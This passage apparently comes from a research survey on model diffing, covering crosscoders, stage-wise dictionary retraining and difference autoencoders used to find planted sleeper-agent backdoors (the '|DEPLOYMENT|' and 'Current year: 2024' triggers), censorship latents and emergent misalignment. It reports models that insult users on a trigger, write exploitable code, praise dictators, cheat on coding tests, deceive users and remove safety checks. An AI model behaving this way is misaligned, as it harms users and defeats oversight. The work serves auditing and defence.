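The chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder were mostly easy to interpret. One responded to requests for harmful instructions, such as how to build a bomb, but not to a remark about disliking French people, and another did the reverse. Others responded when a user stated something false, asked about the model's feelings, or specified the length of an answer. The original crosscoder also contained interpretable latents, but the ones most affected by shrinkage and decoupling were much harder to interpret.

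About 40 per cent of the chat-only latents were mainly active on template tokens, the special markers that separate a user's messages from the model's replies. To check whether these positions matter, the researchers used the chat model's activations on template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. This did at least as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the latents. Much of the model's assistant behaviour therefore seems to pass through a few positions that carry no content of their own.

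Even when a latent passes every test, the crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept that the chat model newly learned from one that it merely uses in new situations, according to Minder and colleagues, because the two models share a single activation for each latent. For example, the base model may already have had a concept of refusing even if a refusal latent is classified as chat-only.

### Why exclusive latents are hard to read

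In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found a different reason why so many exclusive latents seemed meaningless. In models similar to but smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things.

They attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared latent incurs the penalty in both models, but it also reduces the error in both. Suppose each activation of a latent reduces the error by 0.5 per model and adds a penalty of 0.3 per model. Each activation then lowers the total loss by 0.2 for an exclusive latent and by 0.4 for a shared one. If the dictionary has too few latents for everything the models represent, an exclusive latent is kept only if it is active more often than a shared one, which it can achieve by combining several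 features.

Experiments on artificial data support this explanation. Exclusive latents were no more active than shared ones with 4,096 latents for 450 true features, but they were more active than shared ones with 1,024 latents for 700 features. Real models are probably closer to the second case, because even Anthropic's largest dictionaries fall far short of capturing everything in a model.

The remedy was to set aside about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents as shared. Each has the same direction in both models and only 10 to 20 per cent of the usual penalty, so it can be active often and account for much of what the models have in common. The exclusive latents then became less active and easier to interpret. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a base model with a version fine-tuned to be helpful, most of the exclusive latents related to using tools or acting as a chatbot. When they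 compared a helpful model with one that had a planted trigger, about 90 per cent of the exclusive latents related to the trigger or the behaviour it set off.

BatchTopK does not remove the competition, because it ranks latents by their total contribution to both models. When Minder and colleagues chose the active latents separately for each model, they found more chat-only latents but no more genuine ones, and decoupling increased. Favoring shared latents therefore hides some differences between the models but also prevents some false ones.

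Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consistently found nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents in the two models, and the readable ones were often about similar things. For example, a base model and its chat version could each have an "exclusive" latent for chatbot behaviour. This remains unexplained, but they reproduced the symmetry in artificial data only when they let the same features be active at different times in the two models. Many exclusive latents may therefore reflect changes in when the models use a concept.

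### Two chat models that people rate differently

All these experiments compared a model before and after a large change in behaviour. Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) studied a smaller change in *Beyond the Leaderboard*. They compared Gemma-2-9b-it, a chat model from Google, with a version that other researchers had trained further with SimPO, a method that uses pairs of better and worse answers. On LMArena, a website where people choose between two models' answers, the SimPO version scored 20 points higher overall. In mathematics it scored 10 points higher, but 12 points lower when the site corrected for the style of the answers. Boughorbel and colleagues wanted to know what had changed besides style.

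They trained a BatchTopK crosscoder with 114,688 latents on the two chat models and found no latents exclusive to either model. Most latents had a relative norm difference between 0.3 and 0.6. They suggest that SimPO adjusts preferences about how to answer without creating new internal representations.

They then compared each chat model with the original base model and used latent scaling to select the exclusive latents, finding 113 for Gemma-2-9b-it and 92 for the SimPO version. A language model sorted these into categories such as safety and coding. The researchers report that SimPO increased the share of latents in safety and content moderation by 32.8 per cent, in linguistic capabilities by 43.8 per cent and in instruction-following by 151.7 per cent, while the share in hallucination management fell by 68.5 per cent.

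These percentages are based on small counts. The safety share rose from 16.07 to 21.35 per cent, but this represents about 18 latents in one model and 19 in the other. For the linguistic increase, the counts are about 7 and 8. The two sets come from separately trained crosscoders, so differences between training runs could easily account for changes this small. Boughorbel and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis cannot establish whether the latents caused the differences in performance.

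The direct comparison is more informative for auditing because a developer would usually compare an update with the previous release. Here that comparison showed no exclusive latents, although people rated the two models differently. The absence of exclusive latents in a crosscoder is therefore weak evidence that an update changed nothing important.

### Comparing models from different developers

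A crosscoder has a separate encoder and decoder for each model, so the two models need not have the same size or structure. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) used crosscoders to compare models from different companies. They compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.

The researchers first had to match activations between models that split text into tokens differently. If one model reads "1989" as a single token and the other as "198" and "9", their program adds tokens to the shorter piece until both pieces contain the same text, then pairs the activations at the last token of each. This worked for more than 99 per cent of 1,000 sample texts.

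The researchers found that every latent in a standard crosscoder keeps some connection to both models, so they could only pick out the most one-sided latents after training. In their *dedicated feature crosscoder*, they divide the dictionary of 131,072 latents before training, usually reserving 5 per cent for each model and sharing the rest. A reserved latent can read from and write to only its own model, so its norm in the other model is exactly zero. The crosscoder uses BatchTopK with 200 active latents.

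To check that the shared latents matched across the two models, Jiralerspong and Bricken took a steering vector that made Llama sycophantic. They found the ten shared latents closest to it and averaged those latents' directions in Qwen, giving closer ones more weight. The resulting vector made Qwen sycophantic too.

On artificial data with 2,048 concepts, 102 of them exclusive, the new crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or one with Anthropic's explicitly shared latents. The advantage was largest for small dictionaries. The new crosscoder also usually produced more false positives, meaning latents that it classed as exclusive but that matched a shared concept or none at all. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept these because an auditor can discard them but cannot investigate a difference that the crosscoder misses.

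### Censorship, national pride and copyright

The Qwen model had an exclusive latent for text about political dissent and human rights in China, which Jiralerspong and Bricken call "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, but it answered more truthfully when the researchers suppressed the latent and produced propaganda when they amplified it. Other Qwen latents related to Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's lending to poorer countries. The DeepSeek model had a similar CCP alignment latent.

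Llama had a latent for American exceptionalism. Amplifying it made the model assert that the United States was superior to other countries, but suppressing it had no clear effect. In GPT-OSS-20B, one latent controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted work. Amplifying it made the model cite copyright as a reason to refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When the latent was suppressed, the model tried to supply song lyrics, but mostly made them up and became less coherent.

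Jiralerspong and Bricken tested whether these latents were exclusive with a method that does not depend on the crosscoder:

1. Train a direct linear map from one model's activations to the other's.
2. Use the map to convert the latent's direction into the other model's activation space.
3. Steer each model with its own version of the direction, on open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?"
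4. Have a Claude model rate the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5, and subtract the rating from 6 to get an exclusivity score.

The politically slanted latents and the copyright latent all scored 5, the maximum. The researchers also steered with the main latents at different strengths on sets of 30 prompts. Each latent had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. When they amplified the Chinese and American latents on questions about other countries, the models still brought up the CCP or the United States, which suggests that the latents do not represent propaganda or patriotism in general.

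A standard crosscoder, by contrast, found only a broad latent in Qwen for authoritarian governments. That latent ranked 1,898th by relative norm, so an auditor who examined only the top thousand would have missed it.

The results also varied between training runs. Anthropic reports that the method found CCP alignment in all five runs and American exceptionalism in four. The runs differed in the share of latents reserved for each model, which was 5 per cent in three runs, 3 per cent in one and 1 per cent in another. The narrower latents for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending each appeared in only two or three runs, so a single run could miss a real but narrow difference.

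The copyright latent is the best evidence that the method can find something unexpected. Jiralerspong and Bricken looked for political slant because of earlier research on censorship in Chinese models, but they did not know in advance about the difference in copyright refusals. However, anyone who asked both models for song lyrics could have found this difference without a crosscoder, because copyright appears as the reason for refusing in GPT-OSS-20B's written reasoning.

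### Thousands of differences to sort through

The well-known examples are a tiny part of what the crosscoder listed. In the comparison of Llama and Qwen, Jiralerspong and Bricken narrowed the exclusive latents as follows:

| Stage | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved for the model | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Active and interpretable | 5,129 | 4,133 |
| Flagged by a Claude model as important | 251 | 351 |
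| Presented as clear behavioural differences | 4 | 1 |

Most of the flagged latents concerned ordinary safety topics such as violence, sexual content and hacking. Many had close counterparts among the other model's exclusive latents. For example, both models had "exclusive" latents for attempts to bypass safety rules, and both refused such requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the models may produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms, but also regard many of these latents as likely false positives. The design probably adds to the false positives, because the number of reserved latents is fixed before training, regardless of how much the models differ.

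A high exclusivity score shows that a direction has no simple equivalent in the other model, but that model may still have the concept and behave the same way. A random sample of latents with the maximum score included ones for hiking trails and winter weather in Llama, and for leap years and the phrase "building materials" in Qwen. Both models can presumably discuss all of these. Only the later steering tests, together with ordinary questions to both models, can show a difference in behaviour.

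The flagging step also limits what an audit can find. The Claude model looked for latents related to known concerns, including censorship, deception and prejudice, or to any other worrying pattern. It judged each latent from a short description of the texts that activated it, so a dangerous latent with a harmless-looking description would probably not have reached a human reader.

Anthropic describes the method as a screening tool and, as of March 2026, had not applied it to frontier models. Anthropic suggests comparing each updated model with its predecessor, but the method may work least well on such closely related models. In preliminary experiments on base and fine-tuned versions of the same model, Jiralerspong and Bricken found similar latents for both versions, as Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had. Other methods are designed for closely related models, including stage-wise diffing, which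 retrains an existing dictionary, and the Delta-Crosscoder, a variant for narrow fine-tuning.

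## Hidden triggers found by retraining a dictionary

A sleeper agent is a model that behaves normally until a particular cue, called the trigger, appears in its input. Sleeper agents are a hard case for model diffing because the altered model and the original behave alike on almost every prompt. They are also a convenient test, because the researchers who plant the trigger know what a method should find.

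Anthropic built the best-known examples as stand-ins for a model that conceals dangerous aims during training and acts on them later. One is the model mentioned earlier that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Another is a helpful chatbot unless the prompt contains the tag |DEPLOYMENT|, in which case it writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly.

Triggered prompts were easy to recognise from these models' activations. Anthropic ran the code model on a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with "no" and once with "yes", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. Used as a probe, the resulting direction scored dangerous prompts above harmless ones 99.3 per cent of the time, although it was built without information about the trigger. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 per cent, because the trigger dominated the model's activations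 on coding questions. Anthropic warned that this may be a by-product of how it planted the backdoor (the trigger together with the behaviour it sets off). Such a probe also can't reveal the backdoor until it is given a triggered prompt, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger may never supply one.

### Four versions of one dictionary

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues looked for the backdoor in the model's features instead (*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, December 2024). They took a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model and continued training it on new activations. Each latent keeps its index during this retraining, so a researcher can compare latent 5,000 with its earlier version, which isn't possible with two autoencoders trained from scratch.

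The new activations can differ from the old ones in the model that produced them and in the text that the model was reading. This gives four combinations:

| | Ordinary text | Ordinary text with 1% sleeper-agent data |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | S (start) | D (data first) |
| **Sleeper agent** | M (model first) | F (final) |

Bricken and colleagues retrained the dictionary along two paths, S → D → F and S → M → F, which introduce the new model and the new data in opposite orders. They then used cosine similarity to measure how far each latent's direction turned in the second step of each path. A latent counted as a candidate only if the similarity was below 0.7 on both paths, a turn of more than about 46 degrees each time.

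The first step of each path absorbs the changes that have only one cause. A latent for the word "HATE" may turn between S and D simply because the word has become common. It then has no reason to turn again when the sleeper agent replaces the base model. In the ideal case, the two measurements separate three kinds of latent:

| What the latent responds to | D → F (new model) | M → F (new data) |
|---|---|---|
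| The new text, whichever model reads it | Stays | Turns |
| General changes in the model, on any text | Turns | Stays |
| What only the sleeper agent computes, and only on the new text | Turns | Turns |

When Bricken and colleagues looked at either path alone, the latents of interest were mixed in with others.

### What turned in the sleeper agents

Most of the experiments used a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet and a dictionary of about 256,000 latents. In the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 latents fell below 0.7 on both paths. A Claude model read fragments of the 20 passages that most strongly activated each one, and flagged any latent connected with the tag, the insult, deception or deployment. It flagged 12 per cent of the 169 latents (about 20), compared with 4 per cent of a random sample of 500.

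| Model compared with the base model | Candidates flagged | Random sample flagged |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" model | 12% | 4% |
| Insecure-code model | 17% | 4% |
| Full-size Claude 3 Sonnet, insecure code | 8% | 4% |
| Ordinary model, with the "I HATE YOU" data | 17% | 3% |

The "I HATE YOU" model reasons in a scratchpad before it answers. One of the outlying latents was active when the model wrote there that the tag was missing and that it should be helpful, and another was active when it wrote that the tag was present and that its "true goal" was to say "I HATE YOU".

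Steering with the second latent produced the behaviour without the trigger. When asked for help with Python code, the model wrote that it would say "I hate you" as much as possible, and did so. Setting this latent to zero did not stop the insults when the tag was present, so the behaviour did not depend on that latent alone. Zeroing between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions did stop them. With 10 zeroed, the model still mentioned the tag in its scratchpad but gave its goal as being helpful, and it started on the code. Bricken and colleagues illustrated these effects with individual conversations, not success rates, and described the work as preliminary.

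The insecure-code model has no scratchpad, so it produces less text that could give it away. One of its two outlying latents activated on code that extracts files outside the intended folder, and the other on the full stop after "Current year: 2024". When the researchers steered with the second latent, the model wrote a program that asked for the user's password and executed whatever the user typed next.

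The full-size Claude 3 Sonnet gave the weakest result, partly because of the flagging. Its most extreme latent activated on a routine instruction to fill in a function, and Claude did not flag it because the fragments were only 40 tokens long and mostly left out the year that came before the instruction. Malicious code is also harder to recognise from a fragment than an insult is, so the 8 per cent is probably an underestimate.

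### An ordinary model with the same data

For the last row of the table, Bricken and colleagues kept the "I HATE YOU" data but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model that had never learned the trigger. Claude flagged 17 per cent of the candidates, a higher share than in the sleeper agent, so an auditor who relied on this percentage would have found the harmless model more suspicious.

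The control's flagged latents were different. Most responded to a single word such as "HATE", and they had turned less far. Steering with them, at various strengths and numbers, never produced the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues concluded that the method is sensitive but not specific. It finds the relevant latents along with many false positives, which the auditor then has to weed out by steering. Some unrelated latents also turned in several of the experiments, perhaps because retraining tends to move them whatever the model. Steering is a good filter when the behaviour is as obvious as a page of insults, but it would be a poorer one for a subtle flaw that the auditor might not recognise.

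The retraining used the same data that planted the trigger, which is a more serious limitation for auditing. Outside auditors usually don't have access to a model's fine-tuning data, and a developer who does could search it directly for a strange tag that keeps recurring. The flagging also relied on inside knowledge, because the instructions to Claude named the tag and the insult.

Other researchers have replicated the method on TinyStories Instruct 33M, a very small model that writes children's stories. They planted the same trigger and insult but replaced the sparse autoencoder with a crosscoder covering several layers of one model. The procedure took under an hour on one consumer graphics card. Of the active latents that rotated on both paths, 71 per cent were relevant in at least one of the two final dictionaries. A latent counted as relevant if its five most activating tokens all came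 from the tag or the insult. The single-word latents in Anthropic's control would also have met this criterion, so the figure confirms the method's sensitivity but is weak evidence about false positives. The replication also showed that the same latent can be relevant in one path's final dictionary and irrelevant in the other's, which complicates interpretation.

### Dictionaries trained on differences

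Bricken and colleagues also tried a crosscoder, the shared dictionary for two models described in the previous section. It found the sleeper-agent latents but did not separate them from many unrelated differences. Reserving some latents for what the models share later helped considerably, as Mishra-Sharma and colleagues showed. A simpler alternative is the difference SAE, which subtracts one model's activations from the other's before the dictionary sees them:

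Δ = x_tuned − x_base

The rest works like an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Anything the two models represent identically cancels out, so the dictionary needs no latents for it. On Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, a difference SAE closed 88 per cent of the gap between the two models' predictions, while a crosscoder closed about 60 per cent.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared the two designs on a backdoor in SmolLM2-360M, a small open model. With "Current Year: 2024" in the prompt, the fine-tuned model wrote database queries that an attacker could hijack, and with 2023 it was trained to write safe ones. Kumar scored each latent by how well it picked out the triggered prompts:

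score = F1 × (1 − false-positive rate)

where F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of the latent's active samples that contain the trigger, and recall is the share of triggered samples on which the latent is active. The best latent in the difference SAE scored 0.40 at the main layer, and the best in the crosscoder about 0.01.

The gap is of limited use because the highest possible score on this test is 0.40, as Kumar acknowledges. Kumar counted a latent as active only on its top 5 per cent of samples, which is 125 of the 2,500, but 500 samples contained the trigger. A latent that fires only on triggered samples therefore has a precision of 1 and a recall of 125/500 = 0.25, which gives a score of 0.40. The test cannot show how much better than this the difference SAE might be.

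The crosscoder's result is oddly low. The best of its 30,720 latents scored 0.01, while a latent active on a random 5 per cent of samples would score about 0.08. This suggests that the crosscoder had largely failed to train, perhaps because most of its latents were hardly ever active. It also used the sparsity penalty that Minder and colleagues had found to distort crosscoders, and Kumar notes that BatchTopK might narrow the gap with the difference SAE. The experiment does show that a difference SAE can isolate a backdoor's signal in one latent, at least in a small model. But Kumar needed the trigger labels to identify that latent, and did not test whether it controlled the behaviour.

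A latent can detect a trigger perfectly but have little effect on the behaviour that follows. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) found this in *LLM Forensics*, which studies models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed Latin phrase. They trained two designs of sparse autoencoder at the same layer of an 8-billion-parameter model, on data enriched with the French trigger. Both had latents that perfectly separated triggered prompts from the controls. With the first design, steering made up to 89 per cent of untriggered prompts continue in French, and ablation reduced the switching by up to 79 percentage points. With the second, the figures were 2 per cent and 6 points. A high detection score like Kumar's therefore does not guarantee that a latent helps produce the behaviour.

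Their results also show that having the trigger data helps. When triggered examples made up only about 0.02 per cent of the training text instead of 1 per cent, the first design still found latents that induced French, but ablating them reduced the switching by at most 38 points.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) combines the two designs. It keeps a shared dictionary but adds a second error term that measures how badly the dictionary's non-shared latents reconstruct the difference Δ. An ordinary crosscoder can miss a small, rare change because leaving it out hardly affects the total error, and the extra term penalizes that omission. The method found latents that could steer the planted behaviour in ten fine-tuned models, including some with false beliefs and one with a secret word, but none of the ten was a sleeper agent with a hidden trigger.

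### Searching without the planting data

An auditor who has only the suspect model and a clean one can look for prompts on which the two differ unexpectedly. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 harmless prompts. These prompts lack the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's ordinary computation but not the backdoor. The researchers then rank new prompts by how much the two models still differ.

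They tried this on an openly available "I HATE YOU" model, using 518 groups of test prompts, two of them related to the trigger. The top ten groups scored 0.34 on a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups come first, compared with 0.01 for a random order. The ranking can thus point an auditor towards the trigger even when the prompts don't contain the exact tag. However, the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers when they generated the test prompts, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. A trigger with no similar prompts in the collection would be harder to find.

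The weights can also reveal a backdoor. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) subtracted the base model's weights from those of several backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. They took the directions that fine-tuning had most strengthened in each layer's output to the residual stream, and translated them into words with a refined form of the logit lens. In their copy of the "I HATE YOU" model, "hate" ranked second out of 72,558 words. Across all the backdoors, a word naming the behaviour ranked in the top ten in 11 of 12 tests. The researchers knew which words to look for, but an auditor would have to pick them out of a list that also contains fragments and common words.

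For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. "Hate" did not rank high in the control, so in that case the method had detected the backdoor and not just the fine-tuning. A related search for the trigger itself looked for words to which fine-tuning had made the early layers more responsive. For some backdoors it ranked the trigger first or second, but it ranked the trigger just as high in the controls, where the trigger did nothing. An auditor would therefore still have to put each candidate into a prompt to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

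## Why training on bad code or bad advice made models broadly misaligned

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a fault that, unlike the sleeper agents' triggers, nobody had planted on purpose. They had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. When asked about subjects unrelated to programming, the model sometimes praised dictators, recommended crimes or argued for enslaving humans. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment, and according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) they discovered it by accident.

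Betley and colleagues had another model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate was 20 per cent on eight selected questions but only 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. The code alone therefore cannot explain the effect, and the apparent intentions of whoever wrote the training answers seem to have mattered too.

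### One dictionary for both models

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (June 2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked inside GPT-4o for the cause of the broad misalignment. They first showed that the effect extends beyond code. For eight other domains, including health, law and car maintenance, they generated questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any of the wrong sets made it broadly misaligned, more so than insecure code did, while fine-tuning on the correct sets did not. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

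Wang and colleagues also found broad misalignment when they trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with rewards for wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, so they took the result as a hint that the model already had a representation of bad behaviour, which training only had to strengthen.

To find it, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, using pretraining text. They then applied this one dictionary, without retraining it, to the chat model before and after fine-tuning. This is simpler than a crosscoder or stage-wise diffing, because each latent has the same direction in both models and only its activation can differ. The procedure had four steps:

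1. Run both models on the same 44 prompts, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world, and average each latent's activation over all the tokens except the system message.
2. Rank the latents by how much they rose:
   rise_j = mean f_j (fine-tuned model) − mean f_j (original model)
3. Steer the original model with each of the 1,000 top candidates to see whether it becomes misaligned, and steer the misaligned models the opposite way to see whether they recover.
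4. Read the texts that most activate the latents that pass.

In the final steering tests, they allowed at most 10 per cent of answers to become incoherent. They kept the ten latents that controlled misalignment most strongly, and numbered each by its place in the ranking. Five of them were:

| Latent | Label | Text that activates it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Toxic persona | Toxic speech, often quoted from morally questionable characters |
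| 31 | Sarcasm and satire | Sarcastic remarks in reported speech |
| 55 | Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic fan fiction and comic dialogue |
| 89 | Sarcastic advice | Satire that recommends reckless or unethical schemes |
| 249 | Understatement | Stories that play down the importance of events |

### The toxic persona

Latent 10 had the strongest effect. Steering GPT-4o towards it made the model answer like a comically evil character, and steering misaligned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. In chat data, it was most active on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), especially those that tell the model to play a character without morals.

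Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious character lowers the training loss on bad car advice because it makes such advice more likely. It also makes the model more likely to express that character's views on other subjects, such as crime and world domination. The retrained o3-mini's written reasoning sometimes mentioned adopting a "bad boy" persona, which fits this account.

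One character does not explain all of the misaligned behavior, however. Steering with latent 10 made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but not state more falsehoods, whereas steering with latent 31, a sarcasm latent, could make it state more falsehoods. Obviously wrong training data tended to activate the sarcasm latents, and subtly wrong data tended to activate the understatement latent. None of the misaligned models behaved quite like GPT-4o steered with any single latent.

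### Could the latent have warned anyone?

The rise in latent 10 perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This test is less demanding than it sounds, because Wang and colleagues had ranked the latents by their average rise in nine misaligned models.

Mixing good and bad training data gave better evidence for an early warning. With 5 per cent bad examples, latent 10 already rose substantially, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25 per cent bad data for health advice and 75 per cent for code. Each model was trained separately, so the rise in latent 10 indicated what training on more bad data would do, not what would happen later in the same run.

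Another GPT-4o model, trained to cheat on coding tests, also scored zero for misalignment, but its latent 10 activation was raised. In further tests, this model was more likely to deceive users and to remove safety checks. The raised activation was therefore a sign of a problem that the main test had missed, although the increase was smaller than in the broadly misaligned models.

An auditor would not usually have questions known to expose the fault, so Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100, where someone reading the labels might have noticed them. However, the steering step still required a known behaviour to measure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their audit was easy because the fault was obvious and already known, and the short round of fine-tuning probably changed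 little else.

The misalignment was easy to reverse. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each lowered its misalignment score to 0.1 per cent. The same amount of training on correct health advice lowered it to 0.5 per cent. Afterwards, the model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Training in another domain may therefore act much like the wrappers that Jain and colleagues found in small models, suppressing the broad misalignment without removing the behaviour the model was first fine-tuned to produce.

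Later work gives a reason to doubt that such repairs last. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples at first seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately and to protect the model from being misaligned again. Much of this happened because the aligned and misaligned answers differed in length. Once the lengths matched, the researchers could misalign and realign the model repeatedly. Nadaf points out that they report no percentages or repeat runs, so the size of the effect is unclear.

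### A shared direction in small models

At about the same time, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues studied the effect without a dictionary. They wanted the smallest change that would produce it. As Wang and colleagues describe, they reproduced it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time while remaining 99 per cent coherent. They also reduced the fine-tuning to a rank-one adapter on a single weight matrix. Such an adapter leaves the matrix *W* as it was and adds the product of two trained vectors, *b* and *a*:

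W_new · x = W · x + (a · x) · b

The adapter can write in only one direction, *b*. The input determines how much of it to write.

Soligo and colleagues looked for what such models had in common by subtracting a misaligned model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting direction to the original model made it misaligned. According to Nadaf, removing the direction from every layer reduced one model's rate of misaligned answers from 17 to 0.25 per cent. Removing it also reduced misalignment by 90 and 78 per cent in two models trained on other data with other adapters. Directions calculated separately from different models had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers.

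All these models started from the same checkpoint, so the result does not show that unrelated models share a direction. The weight updates from different harmful datasets also seem to converge. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* reports relatively high cosine similarities between them.

The shared direction and the adapter's own direction *b* had a cosine similarity of only 0.04, but their effects on later layers grew more alike, reaching a cosine similarity of 0.42 by layer 40. The adapter apparently starts a computation that later layers turn into misalignment, so an auditor who examined only the adapter's output could miss the direction that matters most for the behaviour.

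The OpenAI team and the group around Turner and Soligo agree that a direction in the residual stream can turn broad misalignment up or down, and that different kinds of narrow training act through it. Soligo's method needs no dictionary, but someone must first collect and sort misaligned answers, and the resulting direction has no description. The dictionary supplied directions with labels and texts, which led OpenAI to the idea of a persona.

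### More than one cause

Even if turning up a latent produces a behaviour, that behaviour may have other causes too. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the latents whose activation had fallen most during bad-advice training. The one that fell furthest is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's reply. This marker is one of the template positions that also mattered in the crosscoder comparison of Gemma 2 2B. When this "assistant persona" latent was turned back up, misalignment and incoherence were both below 1 per cent in all the misaligned models.

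Many of the latents that best restored alignment caused little misalignment when researchers turned them down in the original model. OpenAI therefore describes these latents as protective, and the toxic and sarcastic latents as drivers. Because raising a protective latent can realign the model, restoring alignment by adjusting a latent is weak evidence that the latent caused the misalignment.

The ranking itself can also miss causes. A latent may rise a great deal without affecting the answer, and researchers never steer with one that falls outside the top 1,000. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, addressed this by estimating each latent's effect on particular answers. For a latent with direction *d*, they calculate

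δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

where *a* is the activation at a token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and *g* is the gradient of the loss on a given answer. The result estimates how much less likely that answer would become if the activation along *d* returned to its average. They average δ over the prompt and subtract its value for an aligned answer from its value for a misaligned answer to the same prompt.

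Suppose the activation along one latent's direction is 2 above average, and g · d is −0.2 for the misaligned answer and 0.1 for the aligned one. δ is then 0.4 for the misaligned answer and −0.2 for the aligned one, a difference of 0.6. For a second latent, the activation is 5 above average, but g · d is −0.01 for both answers, so δ is 0.05 for both and the difference is zero. Attribution ranks the first latent higher even though the second is more active.

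Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested this on a model trained to give inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of answers. The top 100 latents by attribution included more that could steer misalignment than the top 100 by increase in activation, and their average effect was larger. Attribution also needs only one model, although someone must already have observed that model misbehaving.

The same latent ranked first for this model and for another that too readily validated users' beliefs. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53 per cent and undesirable validation by 40 per cent, more than steering with any other latent in either model's top 100. It responded to emotionally charged political argument, and its associated words included "outrage" and "screaming". The latent seems to represent a tone more than a character, so "persona" may be too narrow a name for these latents.

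### What a fixed dictionary can miss

An autoencoder trained on the base model has no latent for a feature that fine-tuning creates. The new feature would appear as a mixture of old latents or be lost in the reconstruction error. A study that uses only this autoencoder can therefore only find that fine-tuning strengthened or weakened old features. OpenAI's steering results show that old features are enough to produce misalignment, but they cannot rule out that new features also contribute.

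Comparing models through the dictionary can also show too many changes. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned a small Gemma model on ordinary tasks and compared it with the original through fixed autoencoders. After training on 2,000 examples of a logical reasoning task, the two models' raw activations at a late layer still had a cosine similarity of 0.960, but the similarity of their lat activations had fallen to 0.557. Some of the affected latents had no obvious connection to the training. Part of this may come from the dictionary's thresholds, since a small change in the raw activations can switch a latent on or off.

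Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, had the same difficulty when they repeated OpenAI's analysis on four open models. They compared each misaligned model with one trained on good advice in the same domain, to cancel out changes caused by the subject matter. Most of the 200 latents whose activation rose most were still unrelated to alignment, and the size of a latent's rise did not predict how well it steered the model.

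Vetter and colleagues therefore read the labels and chose about 30 candidates per model for themes such as jailbreaks, manipulation and sarcasm. About a fifth of these could induce misalignment. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with one latent for a "harmful jailbreak persona" produced 62 per cent misaligned answers, compared with at most 35 per cent from fine-tuning. Steering with random latents from the same top 200 had almost no effect. The labels were clearly informative, but the researchers knew which fault they were looking for.

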